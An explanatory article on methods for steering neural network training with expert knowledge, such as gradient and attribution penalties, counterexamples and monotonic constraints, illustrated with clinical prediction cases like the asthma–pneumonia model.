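# Steering predictive models with expert knowledge: methods for guiding neural network training, and their use in clinical risk prediction

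## Why a predictive model may need an expert's correction

A clinical risk model estimates the probability that a patient has, or will have, a given condition or outcome. Riley and colleagues, in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, give the example of QRISK3, which primary care doctors in the United Kingdom use to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease and guide decisions about statins. Developers fit such models to past patients' records. A model can match those records closely and still contain patterns that a clinician would recognise as wrong or as dangerous to act on. Steering means using an expert's knowledge, in addition to the ordinary outcome labels (who died, who had the disease), to change what a model learns or predicts.

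### Asthma in the pneumonia model

In a much-cited case, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*) fitted a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma. Doctors believe asthma raises the risk, but the pattern in the records was real. Asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that followed the model would therefore send asthmatic patients home without the prompt care that had lowered their death rate.

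*The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes how a study team used records from 78 hospitals in 23 American states, covering July 1987 to December 1988, to identify 14,199 adults who had caught pneumonia outside hospital. Of these patients, 1,542 (10.86%) died. Caruana and colleagues fitted their model to 9,847 of the patients, using 46 variables including age, blood pressure and chest X-ray findings. They kept the other 4,352 as held-out data, used only to test the model.

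Their model was a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, and not a neural network. It adds up one curve for each variable and a small number of terms for pairs of variables:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each term in the model can be plotted separately, so the asthma effect appeared in its own graph. Despite the asthma error, the model scored best of those compared on AUC, the usual measure. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, with 0.5 as chance. On the held-out patients, the model reached 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, which average many decision trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression, the standard statistical method.

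The same pattern had already kept an earlier model out of a clinical trial. In the mid-1990s, a research project compared methods for predicting death from pneumonia, including the eight in Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*. Neural networks were the most accurate candidates for the trial. Then a rule-learning program, which was less accurate but produced readable rules, learned that asthma lowers risk. Caruana's later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports that when the team asked the project's doctors about the rule, they thought the pattern was probably real and that faster, more intensive care probably explained it. This explanation rests on clinical judgement about how hospitals treated these patients; Caruana and colleagues report no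 comparison of asthmatic patients with and without intensive care.

The team assumed that the neural network had learned the pattern too. They knew they could retrain it without the asthmatic patients, delete the asthma variable, or relabel asthmatic patients as deaths, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else in it needed repair. The additive model later supported this concern by also showing lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for patients with a history of chest pain. The original project had missed both patterns, which Caruana and colleagues suspect have the same cause as the asthma pattern.

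More data of the same kind would not remove the error. Each label records whether a patient died *after the care that the patient received*. The model therefore estimates an asthmatic patient's risk of death under usual care, but the admission decision depends on the risk if the patient goes home. Ten times as many records from the same hospitals would make the first estimate more precise without adding information about the second risk. Testing on held-out patients would not reveal the mistake either, since they received the same care. A trial that sent some asthmatic patients home at random would supply the missing information, but Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, rules out collecting such data as unethical. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, attribute the problem to a missing variable and propose recording whether the patient had recently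 seen a lung specialist. A model refitted with that variable would probably show that asthma by itself raises the risk. But refitting would require records of enough asthmatic patients who had not had such care, and hospitals that treat asthma promptly will have few of them.

### How a neural network learns

Errors are harder to find in neural networks, which most steering methods address, than in the additive model. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. The last unit turns its sum into a probability. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) note in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* that a network with no layers between its inputs and output is equivalent to logistic regression. The layers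 in between let the network represent curved relationships and interactions, but they also spread the effect of each variable over many weights.

Training searches for weights that make a number called the loss small. For a yes-or-no outcome the usual choice is the cross-entropy,

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, and p is the predicted probability of death. For a patient who died, a prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 costs 2.30. Training software averages this cost over a batch of patients, computes how the average would change with a slight increase in each weight w, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

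w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

The step size η is the learning rate. Training a network consists of repeating this step thousands of times, which is known as gradient descent. The procedure does not distinguish a cause of death from a pattern that results from good treatment, because it adjusts each weight only to improve the fit.

Developers can add an expert's knowledge directly to the loss. In *Medical-informed machine learning*, Sirocchi, Bogliolo and Montagna (2024) describe a "knowledge term" that grows as the model departs from established medical knowledge. The total becomes L + λK, where L is the original loss, K measures the departure, and the steering weight λ sets how much K counts relative to fit to the data. The expert has no influence when λ is zero, but a very large λ makes the model's predictions fit the expert's knowledge even where the records contradict it.

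An expert has to see what a network is doing before objecting to it, and most methods rely on attributions for this, which are scores for how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. In the pneumonia model, the expert can read attributions directly from the curves. Being under 50 contributed about −0.25 to the log odds of death, and being 85 or older contributed about +0.35. A network has no such curves, so software must calculate the scores, for example from how fast the output changes as one input changes. Different formulas can give different scores for the same prediction, so an expert who corrects an attribution is correcting one of several possible summaries of the network.

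### Many models fit the data equally well

Correcting the asthma pattern will probably lower a model's measured accuracy slightly on test patients from the same hospitals, because the pattern helps predict who died in both the training and held-out data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) class such cases, including the asthma model, as structural failures, in which the model that best predicts the records is the wrong one for the decision.

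They contrast this with underspecification, where many different models fit the held-out data equally well. Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model of infection, cases at first grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference, which is 0.2 per day both when β is 0.3 per day and D is 10 days, and when β is 0.7 per day and D is 2 days. Both versions fit the first weeks identically, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infectious in the first version and under 5% in the second. Fitting those weeks more accurately doesn't help to choose between them. A virologist who knows how long patients stay infectious can choose without making the fit worse.

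D'Amour and colleagues also found that neural networks predicting acute kidney injury from hospital records can score alike but rely on different patterns. They trained 15 versions on data from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, varying only the type of network unit and the random starting point. On held-out data, the versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure of precision suited to rare events. The researchers then shifted the time of day of every entry in the test records and removed blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. A model of kidney physiology should not depend much on the time of day or these tests, although both carry some medical information. Performance fell by different amounts in different versions, and two networks that differed only in their random starting point changed their decisions for largely different patients. Some versions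 had come to depend more heavily than others on when and how staff order tests, which varies between hospitals.

Since the model did not need that dependence to fit the data, removing it should not reduce accuracy. In a preliminary test, a network trained without the time stamps matched the original's held-out score. The main argument for steering without losing accuracy is that when several models fit the data equally well, an expert can choose one that meets a requirement without worsening the fit. This holds only if at least one of those models meets the requirement. Where the unwanted pattern helps predict outcomes, as asthma does, the expert has to accept a lower score on the old data in exchange for better decisions.

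Later work suggests that medical models often leave such room. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 image classifiers in groups of 50. Within each group, the models differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, only two models performed significantly worse than the best in their group. Yet the share of images on which equally good models disagreed ranged from 1.2% in one group of blood-cell classifiers to 50% in one group of breast-ultrasound classifiers. Accuracy varied by up to 16% within another breast-ultrasound group, so the models behind the 50% figure may have counted as equally good partly because the test set was too small to tell good models from worse ones.

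Yusufujiang and colleagues found that models disagreed even with only six predictors. They fitted two forms of logistic regression and a neural network to 6,087 patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis (a clot in a leg vein), and all three models reached an AUC of 0.84. For one patient, however, the predicted risks were 1.1%, 2.8% and 1.2%, which fall on both sides of the 2% threshold that doctors commonly use, so models with equal AUCs could lead to different advice. The researchers evaluated the models on the same patients they had fitted them to, and they attribute part of the wider spread across their five methods to poor calibration, meaning predicted risks that run too high or too low overall.

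### The steering loop

The doctors in the pneumonia project reacted to something a program had already learned. Steering often works this way, in a loop of four steps. Software shows an expert part of what the model has learned, the expert responds, developers or software turn the response into a change, and the model is refitted. The display then shows whether the problem is gone. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, trace the approach to EluciDebug, an email-sorting program that showed users which words it relied on to tell work messages from personal ones and let them raise or lower the importance of each word. If a message about baseball was misfiled, the user could point to the word that caused the mistake, which relabeling the message would not identify. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022)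 names the stages Select, Explain, Obtain and Revise, where Select means choosing which cases to show the expert.

Experts can also supply knowledge once, before training. Von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019) call this *Informed Machine Learning* and sort its methods by the source of the knowledge, its form (equations, logic rules, simulation results) and its place in the modelling process. A penalty in the loss works the same way whether a doctor wrote it in advance or after seeing an attribution, but a doctor writing in advance can only address errors they foresee. A doctor could easily have stated beforehand that asthma does not protect against pneumonia, but would have been less likely to think of saying the same about chest pain. The second dataset that Caruana and colleagues studied, on hospital readmission, had 3,956 variables to consider. Correcting a model after inspecting it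 can catch errors that nobody foresaw, provided that the display reveals them. It also takes more of the expert's time, and Teso and colleagues warn that poorly informed feedback can make a model worse.

Human intervention during training is not always steering. In *Interactive Training* (2025), a person watched GPT-2, a small language model, as it trained and adjusted the learning rate by hand, which gave a lower loss on validation data than a fixed schedule. The person contributed skill in optimisation but no knowledge of the subject matter.

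### Where the knowledge enters

An expert can change a model at six points, and the table applies each to the asthma error. Caruana and colleagues proposed the changes to the data and to the finished model, and Weld and Bansal proposed adding a variable. The other three entries are illustrations.

| Point of entry | What changes | Applied to asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The cases or labels used for training | Leave out asthmatic patients, or relabel them |
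| Variables | The inputs available to the model | Delete asthma, or add recent specialist care |
| Loss | The quantity that training makes small | Penalise any attribution by which asthma lowers risk |
| Model structure | The relationships the model can represent | Impose a monotonic constraint, so that asthma never lowers the prediction |
| Intermediate concepts | Readable quantities computed before the output | Let a doctor correct a predicted "severity on arrival" |
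| Finished model | The fitted parts or the output | Set the asthma curve to zero, or redraw it |

Experts have less direct control over the result when they make a change at an earlier stage of building the model. For instance, wheezing and chronic lung disease are also among the 46 inputs, so a model refitted without the asthma variable may recover much of the same pattern from them. Redrawing a curve in the fitted model has an exact and immediate effect, but this is possible only in models that have such curves.

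These methods come from research communities that for years had little contact. The pneumonia project of the 1990s gave doctors rules they could read and delete, and Caruana and colleagues extended that control to more accurate models in 2015. In the same year, Todd Kulesza and colleagues published EluciDebug, which grew out of research on user interfaces. Andrew Ross and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in 2017 with a loss that penalises reliance on the wrong inputs, and in 2019 von Rueden and colleagues surveyed the separate tradition of building prior knowledge into models. Training that uses knowledge about correct explanations as well as labels is now called explanation-guided learning. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026) observe in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* that most of this work still deals with classification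 and uses experts only to identify which features or image regions matter. Their method lets an expert specify how a network's average prediction should change with a variable.

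## Penalising reliance on features the expert rejects

Most explanation-guided methods start from an expert's judgement that some input should not matter to the prediction. Developers turn that judgement into a second term in the loss. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, write the general form as

L_pred(f(X), Y) + λ L_exp(ξ(f, X, Y), Ẽ)

Here f is the model, X the inputs, Y the labels, and L_pred the ordinary loss, such as the cross-entropy. The explanation method ξ computes the model's attributions, and Ẽ is the expert's rationale. L_exp measures the distance between the two, and λ is the steering weight. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) suggests absolute differences or a cross-entropy for this distance. The version in *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) adds a third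 term that depends only on the attributions and favours ones that people can read. For images, the rationale is usually a box or outline around the relevant region. For a table of patient records, it could be a list of columns to ignore.

### Penalising input gradients

Much of the later work builds on the loss that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed for neural networks and other differentiable models. Their attribution is the input gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes and the others stay fixed:

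L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The index n runs over cases, k over classes and j over features. yₙₖ is 1 if case n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of that class, and xₙⱼ is the value of feature j in case n. The expert supplies the matrix A, in which Aₙⱼ is 1 where feature j should be irrelevant for case n and 0 elsewhere. The first term is the cross-entropy. The second term grows with the size of the gradient on each rejected feature, and λ₁ is its steering weight. The third term, weighted by λ₂, keeps the network's weights θᵢ small, which is a standard guard against overfitting.

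The loss shrinks gradients on features the expert marks as irrelevant and leaves the rest alone. Ross and colleagues also considered rewarding large gradients on relevant features, but nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and in many models they should be small for clear-cut cases. They preferred penalising gradients on irrelevant features to deleting the features, because the expert's marks may be imprecise.

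A logistic model with one input x and two classes shows what the second term measures. Let p be the predicted probability of the outcome and w the weight on x. The slope of log p with respect to x is w(1 − p), and the slope of log(1 − p) is −wp. Their sum is

w(1 − 2p)

With w = 2 and p = 0.8 this is −1.2, so the penalty before weighting is its square, 1.44. If the patient did have the outcome, the cross-entropy for the same prediction is 0.22, so a λ₁ of about 0.15 would make the weighted penalty equal to the cross-entropy.

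The penalty is zero at p = 0.5, however large w is, because log p + log(1 − p) reaches its maximum there and so has zero slope. But the probability itself is most sensitive to x at that point. Its slope, wp(1 − p), is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and only 0.32 at p = 0.8 when w = 2. The patients whose predictions depend most on the rejected feature therefore contribute nothing to the penalty. This hardly matters in logistic regression, because all patients share one w and the penalty on confident predictions shrinks it for everyone. A neural network can have a different slope for each patient, so predictions near p = 0.5 may still depend on the feature after training has removed that dependence elsewhere.

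Training can also lower the penalty without changing w, by making predictions less confident. Moving p from 0.8 to 0.7 cuts the penalty from 1.44 to 0.64. This raises the cross-entropy if the confident prediction was right, but a clinical team that relies on the probabilities should still check calibration after steering. Penalising the slope of the log odds, which equals w for every patient, would avoid both problems in this example. Ross and colleagues tried the log probability of the predicted class alone and found it slightly less stable than the sum.

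Developers usually choose settings such as λ₁ by measuring accuracy on validation data. That fails here because the validation data contain the same shortcut, so a network that uses it scores well. Ross and colleagues instead advise raising λ₁ until the first two terms are similar in size. In their test, a tenfold error in λ₁ made little difference, but a far larger value left the network no better than guessing.

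Their main experiments used data to which they had added a shortcut. In Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each image has a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square encodes the digit in the training images and is random in the test images. A small network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in testing, compared with 96% in testing on digits without squares. Penalising the gradients in the squares returned test accuracy to the level of the unaltered digits.

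The second dataset was a table that joined four measurements of iris flowers to 30 measurements of breast tumours, so that either group of columns could predict the class. Across 350 random splits of its 100 rows, the unpenalised network averaged 92% accuracy, which fell to 81% when the researchers removed the flower columns from the test rows. The penalised network scored almost the same with and without those columns. This is a favourable case for the penalty, because the shortcut occupied four known columns and the tumour measurements could predict the class on their own.

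The expert does not have to annotate every case. On a set of toy images that two different rules could classify, switching the network from one rule to the other took annotations on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough when every training batch included some of them. When no expert knows which inputs to reject, Ross and colleagues train a series of networks, penalising each for relying on the inputs that mattered most to the earlier ones, and let an expert choose among them. On Decoy MNIST, the second network in the series already matched the accuracy on unaltered digits, although nobody had marked the squares. The procedure exploits underspecification by finding models that fit the data about equally well while relying on different inputs.

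### A zero slope can hide an effect

The penalty measures slopes only at the training cases, so it can miss the effect of a yes-or-no variable, which is common in clinical tables. Suppose a network's log odds depend on asthma, coded 0 or 1, through the curve 3x² − 2x³. Its slope is 6x(1 − x), which is zero at both 0 and 1, so the penalty is zero for every patient. But the curve rises from 0 to 1 between those points, so a patient with asthma has 2.7 times the odds of an otherwise identical patient without it. No patient has a value between 0 and 1, where the slope is nonzero, so the data provide no evidence against such a curve.

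Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, prove a general form of the problem for Gaussian processes, a family of models that fit smooth curves. Even if the slope with respect to the rejected feature is zero at every training point, changing that feature can shift the prediction by an amount that grows with the change, unless the fitted function is very smooth. In a neural network, developers can usually impose smoothness only on all inputs at once, which also weakens the response to the features that should matter.

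Their remedy adds a worst-case loss for each case, which is the highest loss that can result from changing only the rejected features within a set range. They tested it on a harder version of Decoy MNIST in which half of each image is a decoy. The gradient penalty alone reached 72.5% accuracy, a version of the worst-case method reached 68.1%, and the two together reached 96.9%. The gradient penalty made the model respond very little to the decoy but also weakened its response to the digit. The worst-case method preserved the response to the digit but did not fully suppress the response to the decoy. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* uses a similar combination, in a loss with separate terms for classification, worst-case changes and agreement with the rationale.

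### Correcting the data instead of the loss

An expert's objection can also become new training cases. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, do this with a procedure called CAIPI. It begins with a model fitted to a few labelled cases and a pool of unlabelled ones, and repeats five steps:

1. Software selects a case from the pool, typically one about which the model is uncertain.
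2. The model predicts its label, and LIME explains the prediction. LIME is a program that varies the case at random, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The largest coefficients are the explanation.
3. The expert checks both. If the prediction is wrong, the expert supplies the label. If the prediction is right but the explanation includes an irrelevant feature, the expert marks that feature.
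4. For each marked feature, software makes several copies of the case with the same label and a different value of the feature. These copies are called counterexamples.
5. The copies join the training data, and developers refit the model.

In the pneumonia data, a doctor might mark asthma as irrelevant for a patient who survived. The copies would then be identical except that some have asthma and some do not, and all would be labelled as survivors. Teso and Kersting explain the effect with a linear classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. If two copies lie on the edge of the margin, they must have equal scores. They differ only in the rejected feature, so its weight must be zero.

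The new value can be random, a chosen alternative, or one taken from another training case in the same class. The last option does little to reduce reliance on a feature that is strongly correlated with the label, because other cases in the class have nearly the same value.

Teso and Kersting tested random values on 70,000 images of clothing with the same grey corner squares as Decoy MNIST. Test accuracy was 48% without correction, 82% with one counterexample per training image, and 85% with three, about the same as with the gradient penalty. They made counterexamples for every image and simulated an expert who never erred, so the result does not show how many corrections a real expert would need to make. The effect also depended on the model. In a separate test on toy images, a classifier suited to rules with few features moved towards the rule that the corrections supported, while a classifier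 not suited to such rules barely changed.

Counterexamples work with any model, including the tree-based models common in clinical prediction, whereas the gradient penalty requires a differentiable model. However, counterexamples enlarge the training set, and Teso and colleagues note that the penalty needs no extra storage and trains faster, especially with large models. Counterexamples also require a sensible way to alter a case, because a record with a random blood pressure and no other changes may describe a patient who could not exist. The gradient penalty avoids this problem. Both methods push the effect of asthma towards zero, whereas doctors expect asthma to raise the risk. Ross and colleagues left penalties that specify the direction of an effect to future work.

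CAIPI depends on people noticing wrong explanations, and some evidence suggests that they do. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students a simulated model that learned to classify small images. Without explanations, 35% believed that it had learned the correct rule, compared with 65% when the explanations converged on that rule and 12% when they did not. The predictions were the same in all three cases.

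The expert's conclusions also depend on which cases the software selects. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, call the resulting distortion narrative bias. Their synthetic data contained 25 small clusters of one class scattered among points of the other. A classifier trained on about ten examples had found only some of the clusters and misclassified the rest with high confidence. When the software selected uncertain cases, it kept returning to the edges of the known clusters, where the classifier soon performed well. An expert would therefore have seen good predictions and explanations while whole clusters remained undetected. Popordanoska and colleagues propose showing the expert a summary of the whole model and letting them choose the cases. This takes more of the expert's attention, and a rough summary can also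 mislead.

### A plant biologist corrects a network

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) applied the gradient penalty to a shortcut that had entered their data by accident. They wanted to detect a fungal disease in sugar beet leaves. They cut discs from healthy and infected leaves, placed them on agar, a nutrient gel, and imaged most discs daily for five days, which gave 2,410 samples (504 healthy and 1,906 infected). A hyperspectral camera recorded wavelengths from 380 to 1,010 nanometres, well beyond the visible range, and they also extracted ordinary colour images from three of these wavelengths. They divided the data into training and test sets in five different ways, each time keeping all images of a disc in the same set.

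One network reached 99% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on healthy and infected leaves) on the hyperspectral images, and another reached 89% on the colour images. The 99% looked suspicious because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. The researchers examined the networks with Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map from the last convolutional layer, the last stage of the network that preserves positions in the image. For infected leaves, the hyperspectral network was relying on the agar. Measurements confirmed that agar under infected leaves reflected light differently.

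The biologist judged that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction, so the team marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant and retrained the networks, applying the penalty at the last convolutional layer instead of at individual pixels. The hyperspectral network's accuracy fell from 99% to 95%, and its heat maps now highlighted the leaf and, in infected samples, often the disease spots.

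The researchers had no images from outside the laboratory, so they tested the correction by replacing the background in the test images. When they filled it with the average colour of whole training images, the original network scored 50%, which is chance, and the corrected one scored 82%. When they used the average colour of the background alone, the scores were 81% and 87%. The corrected network did better both times, but the estimated benefit was 32 percentage points with the first fill and 6 with the second. The heat maps are weaker evidence, because the researchers chose the steering weight by looking at them.

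The researchers tried penalty weights from 0.1 to 1,000 to stop the colour network from relying on the background, but none worked in every run. They attribute this to missing information, because the corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths that the colour images lack. Penalising a shortcut helps only if the remaining inputs contain enough information to make the prediction.

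Heo and colleagues later retested the penalty on this plant data with a smaller network and an averaged background. The lower of the two class accuracies was 54.8% without steering, 68.2% with the gradient penalty, and 80.1% when they added a worst-case method.

### Penalising other attributions

Other researchers keep the two-term loss but replace the input gradient. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses contextual decomposition, which splits the network's output into a part β due to a chosen group of features and a part γ due to everything else. The method computes this split layer by layer in a forward pass, so β can be calculated without a gradient. The penalty is the absolute difference between β and the expert's target, and the target for a rejected group is zero. Because β measures the contribution of a group, an expert can reject a combination of features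 while accepting each feature alone.

Rieger and colleagues ran their main test on 21,654 images of skin lesions, 2,282 of them malignant. About half of the benign images contained a coloured patch and none of the malignant ones did, so an ordinary network treated a patch as a sign of a benign lesion. Software located the patches by colour, so nobody had to mark them by hand. On test images without patches, their penalty raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.89. Simply removing all images with patches from the training data raised it to 0.88, about half of the gain. The input-gradient penalty scored only 0.75, but memory limits had forced them to train it in small batches and try few settings. In the benchmark from *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, neither penalty improved accuracy on lesions without patches.

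Heo and colleagues broke down the results on these images by type of lesion, and the averages turned out to hide a trade-off.

| Training method | Benign, no patch | Benign, with patch | Malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 72.1% | 98.9% | 62.2% |
| Worst-case training plus gradient penalty | 69.6% | 98.8% | 70.4% |

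Networks trained with either penalty raised fewer false alarms on benign lesions without patches but missed more cancers. Part of the original 79.6% probably came from the shortcut. No malignant image had a patch, so a network that relied on patches would tend to call any lesion without one malignant, and would catch some cancers by accident. Removing the shortcut also removes those detections. A clinic would have to reset the decision threshold after steering and check how many cancers the model then misses.

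Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, object to plain gradients because they can be zero for a feature that matters, as in the asthma curve above. Their alternative, expected gradients, averages the slope along a line between the patient and other patients:

attributionᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

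Here x′ is a randomly chosen training case, α is a random number between 0 and 1, and E is the average over both. When a patient with asthma is compared with one without it, the average slope of 3x² − 2x³ along the line between them is 1. The attribution is therefore 1, the full difference in log odds, whereas the plain gradient is 0.

Erion and colleagues use the term attribution prior for any penalty on attributions, including ones that reject no particular feature. To predict how tumours respond to drugs, they used the penalty Σ Wᵢⱼ(φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ)², where φ̄ᵢ is the average size of gene i's attribution and Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the known link between genes i and j. This penalty favours models that rely on linked genes to a similar degree, and it reduced prediction error. To predict patient deaths from health data, they favoured models that concentrate their attributions on a few variables,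 which improved performance when training data were scarce. Another penalty, which made attributions smoother across neighbouring pixels, made an image classifier more robust to noise but lowered its ordinary test accuracy from 93% to 85%.

Another variant, Right for Better Reasons, replaces gradients with influence functions, which estimate how the model would change if a training case were removed or altered. Teso and colleagues report that this variant is more robust to changes in the model and converges faster. But exact influence functions require inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every weight in the network. For a small network of 10,000 weights, that matrix has 100 million entries, so software has to approximate the calculation.

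| Method | Extra work in training | Models | Public code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients (Ross and colleagues) | Gradients of gradients; more than twice the memory | Differentiable | Yes |
| Counterexamples (Teso and Kersting) | Several new cases per correction | Any | Announced |
| Contextual decomposition (Rieger and colleagues) | A small, fixed amount of memory | Neural networks | Yes |
| Expected gradients (Erion and colleagues) | As little as one more gradient calculation per step | Differentiable | Yes |
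| Influence functions | Approximate inversion of a very large matrix | Differentiable | Not as of 2023 |
| Worst-case training (Heo and colleagues) | A search for the worst change, or bounds that suit only small networks | Differentiable | Yes |

Rieger and colleagues found expected gradients too slow and memory-intensive to run on the skin images. Erion and colleagues attribute this to errors in the other team's re-implementation of their method, and report that expected gradients often trains faster than contextual decomposition.

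### Where the penalty fails

A network can replace a rejected feature with another that carries the same information. If two inputs always have equal values, a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ can move all the weight from the first to the second without changing any prediction. Wheezing could replace asthma in this way, and a doctor would not want to reject wheezing as well.

Rieger and colleagues encountered this problem in tabular data on whether criminal defendants reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, an ordinary network flagged 47% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants as high-risk. Leaving race out of the inputs barely changed these rates, to 44% and 23%, because other variables such as age are distributed differently in the two groups. When the researchers instead used the penalty to make race and its interactions *more* important, so that the network could learn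 how race relates to the other variables, the rates fell to 39% and 20% with no loss of accuracy.

Training with random changes to the rejected features can fail for a similar reason when many features are rejected. Heo and colleagues analyse a linear model with D rejected inputs that each copy the outcome exactly and one legitimate input that measures it with noise of variance 1/K. After training with random perturbations, the legitimate input has weight K/(K + D). With K = 10 and D = 90, its weight is 0.1 and the rejected inputs have a combined weight of 0.9.

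Some shortcuts have no location that an expert could mark. Rieger and colleagues gave each digit its own colour in the training images and inverted the colours in the test images. An ordinary network's test accuracy was 0.2%, the input-gradient penalty did no better, and expected gradients reached 10%, the same as guessing. Contextual decomposition reached 31% because the researchers described the shortcut indirectly. A single pixel has a colour but no shape, so they penalised the contribution of individual pixels. Hospital records can contain such shortcuts too. Staff habits in ordering tests affect hundreds of columns, and an expert who rejected all those columns would leave the model with little to use.

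The penalty can also change the explanation more than the model. The asthma curve is an extreme case, in which the explanation was perfect but the effect was unchanged. Dembinsky and colleagues found in 2026 that attribution penalties improved agreement with the rationale more than they improved behaviour. This makes recent medical results harder to interpret. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026), a penalty moved a network's heat maps onto the disease regions that experts had marked, while validation accuracy stayed comparable to that of an ordinary network. The network could have switched to better evidence, or little could have changed except its heat maps.

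## Constraining how the prediction responds to a variable

Penalizing the features an expert rejects shrinks their effects but doesn't set the direction of those effects. An expert who knows the direction of a variable's effect, or the full shape of the curve relating the variable to the prediction, can require the model to follow it.

### Requiring a direction

A monotonic constraint requires that the prediction never fall, or never rise, as one variable increases. XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, part of the documentation of a public program for fitting tree-based models, defines an increasing constraint as

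f(x₁, …, x, …, xₙ) ≤ f(x₁, …, x′, …, xₙ) whenever x ≤ x′

The constraint compares patients who differ only in the constrained variable, and it applies even to combinations of values that never occur in the records. Patients who differ in several variables can still rank in any order. For example, a 50-year-old with asthma may have a lower predicted risk than an 80-year-old without it.

The constraint also permits a flat response, and training often produces one when the trend in the records is the opposite of the required one. Suppose that 99 of 900 patients without asthma died (11%), as did 5 of 100 patients with asthma (5%). If asthma is the only input and may not lower the prediction, the best fit to these records is the pooled rate for everyone, 104 in 1,000 or 10.4%. XGBoost applies the same principle in its multi-output trees. When the values of two branches violate the required order,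 it gives both branches a common value. The constraint would stop a hospital from sending patients home because they have asthma, but it would not give those patients priority. The model would need the size of the effect for that, and the constraint specifies only the direction. In a model with more inputs, wheezing could also lower the predicted risk for some patients with asthma unless the expert constrains it too.

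### Building the direction into a neural network

The oldest way to make a network monotonic is to restrict the signs of its weights. If a unit's weights are all zero or positive and its activation function never decreases, raising an input cannot lower the unit's output. The same is true of a network built from layers of such units. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) traces the idea to work by Archer and Wang in 1993 and summarises a method for constraining only some of the inputs. The developer marks each input with 1, −1 or 0. In the first layer, the weights on an input marked 1 cannot be negative, those on an input marked −1 cannot be positive, and those on an input marked 0 are unrestricted. No weight in the later layers can be negative. The method adds no weights, and ordinary gradient descent can still train the network.

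Sign restrictions can also limit the shape of the response. Many modern networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which is flat up to zero and then rises in a straight line. Its slope never decreases, and neither does the slope of any network that combines ReLUs with non-negative weights. Such a network cannot represent a risk that rises steeply and then levels off, however many units it has. Functions that flatten at both ends avoid this problem, but their gradients are close to zero in the flat regions, which slows training.

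Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, prove that alternating ReLU with its mirror image, min(0, z), removes the limit. Two such layers can compute

max(0, min(1, αx + 0.5))

which is 0 on the left, rises to 1, and stays there. A large α turns the rise into a step, and a sum of many small steps can follow any increasing curve. With several constrained inputs, four layers are enough to approximate any monotonic function. The layer that Sartor and colleagues recommend in practice is

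W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b

where σ is the ReLU, W⁺ contains the positive weights, W⁻ contains the negative ones, and b is a constant. Both terms rise with x, because the second multiplies a falling function by negative weights. Training can therefore use weights of either sign.

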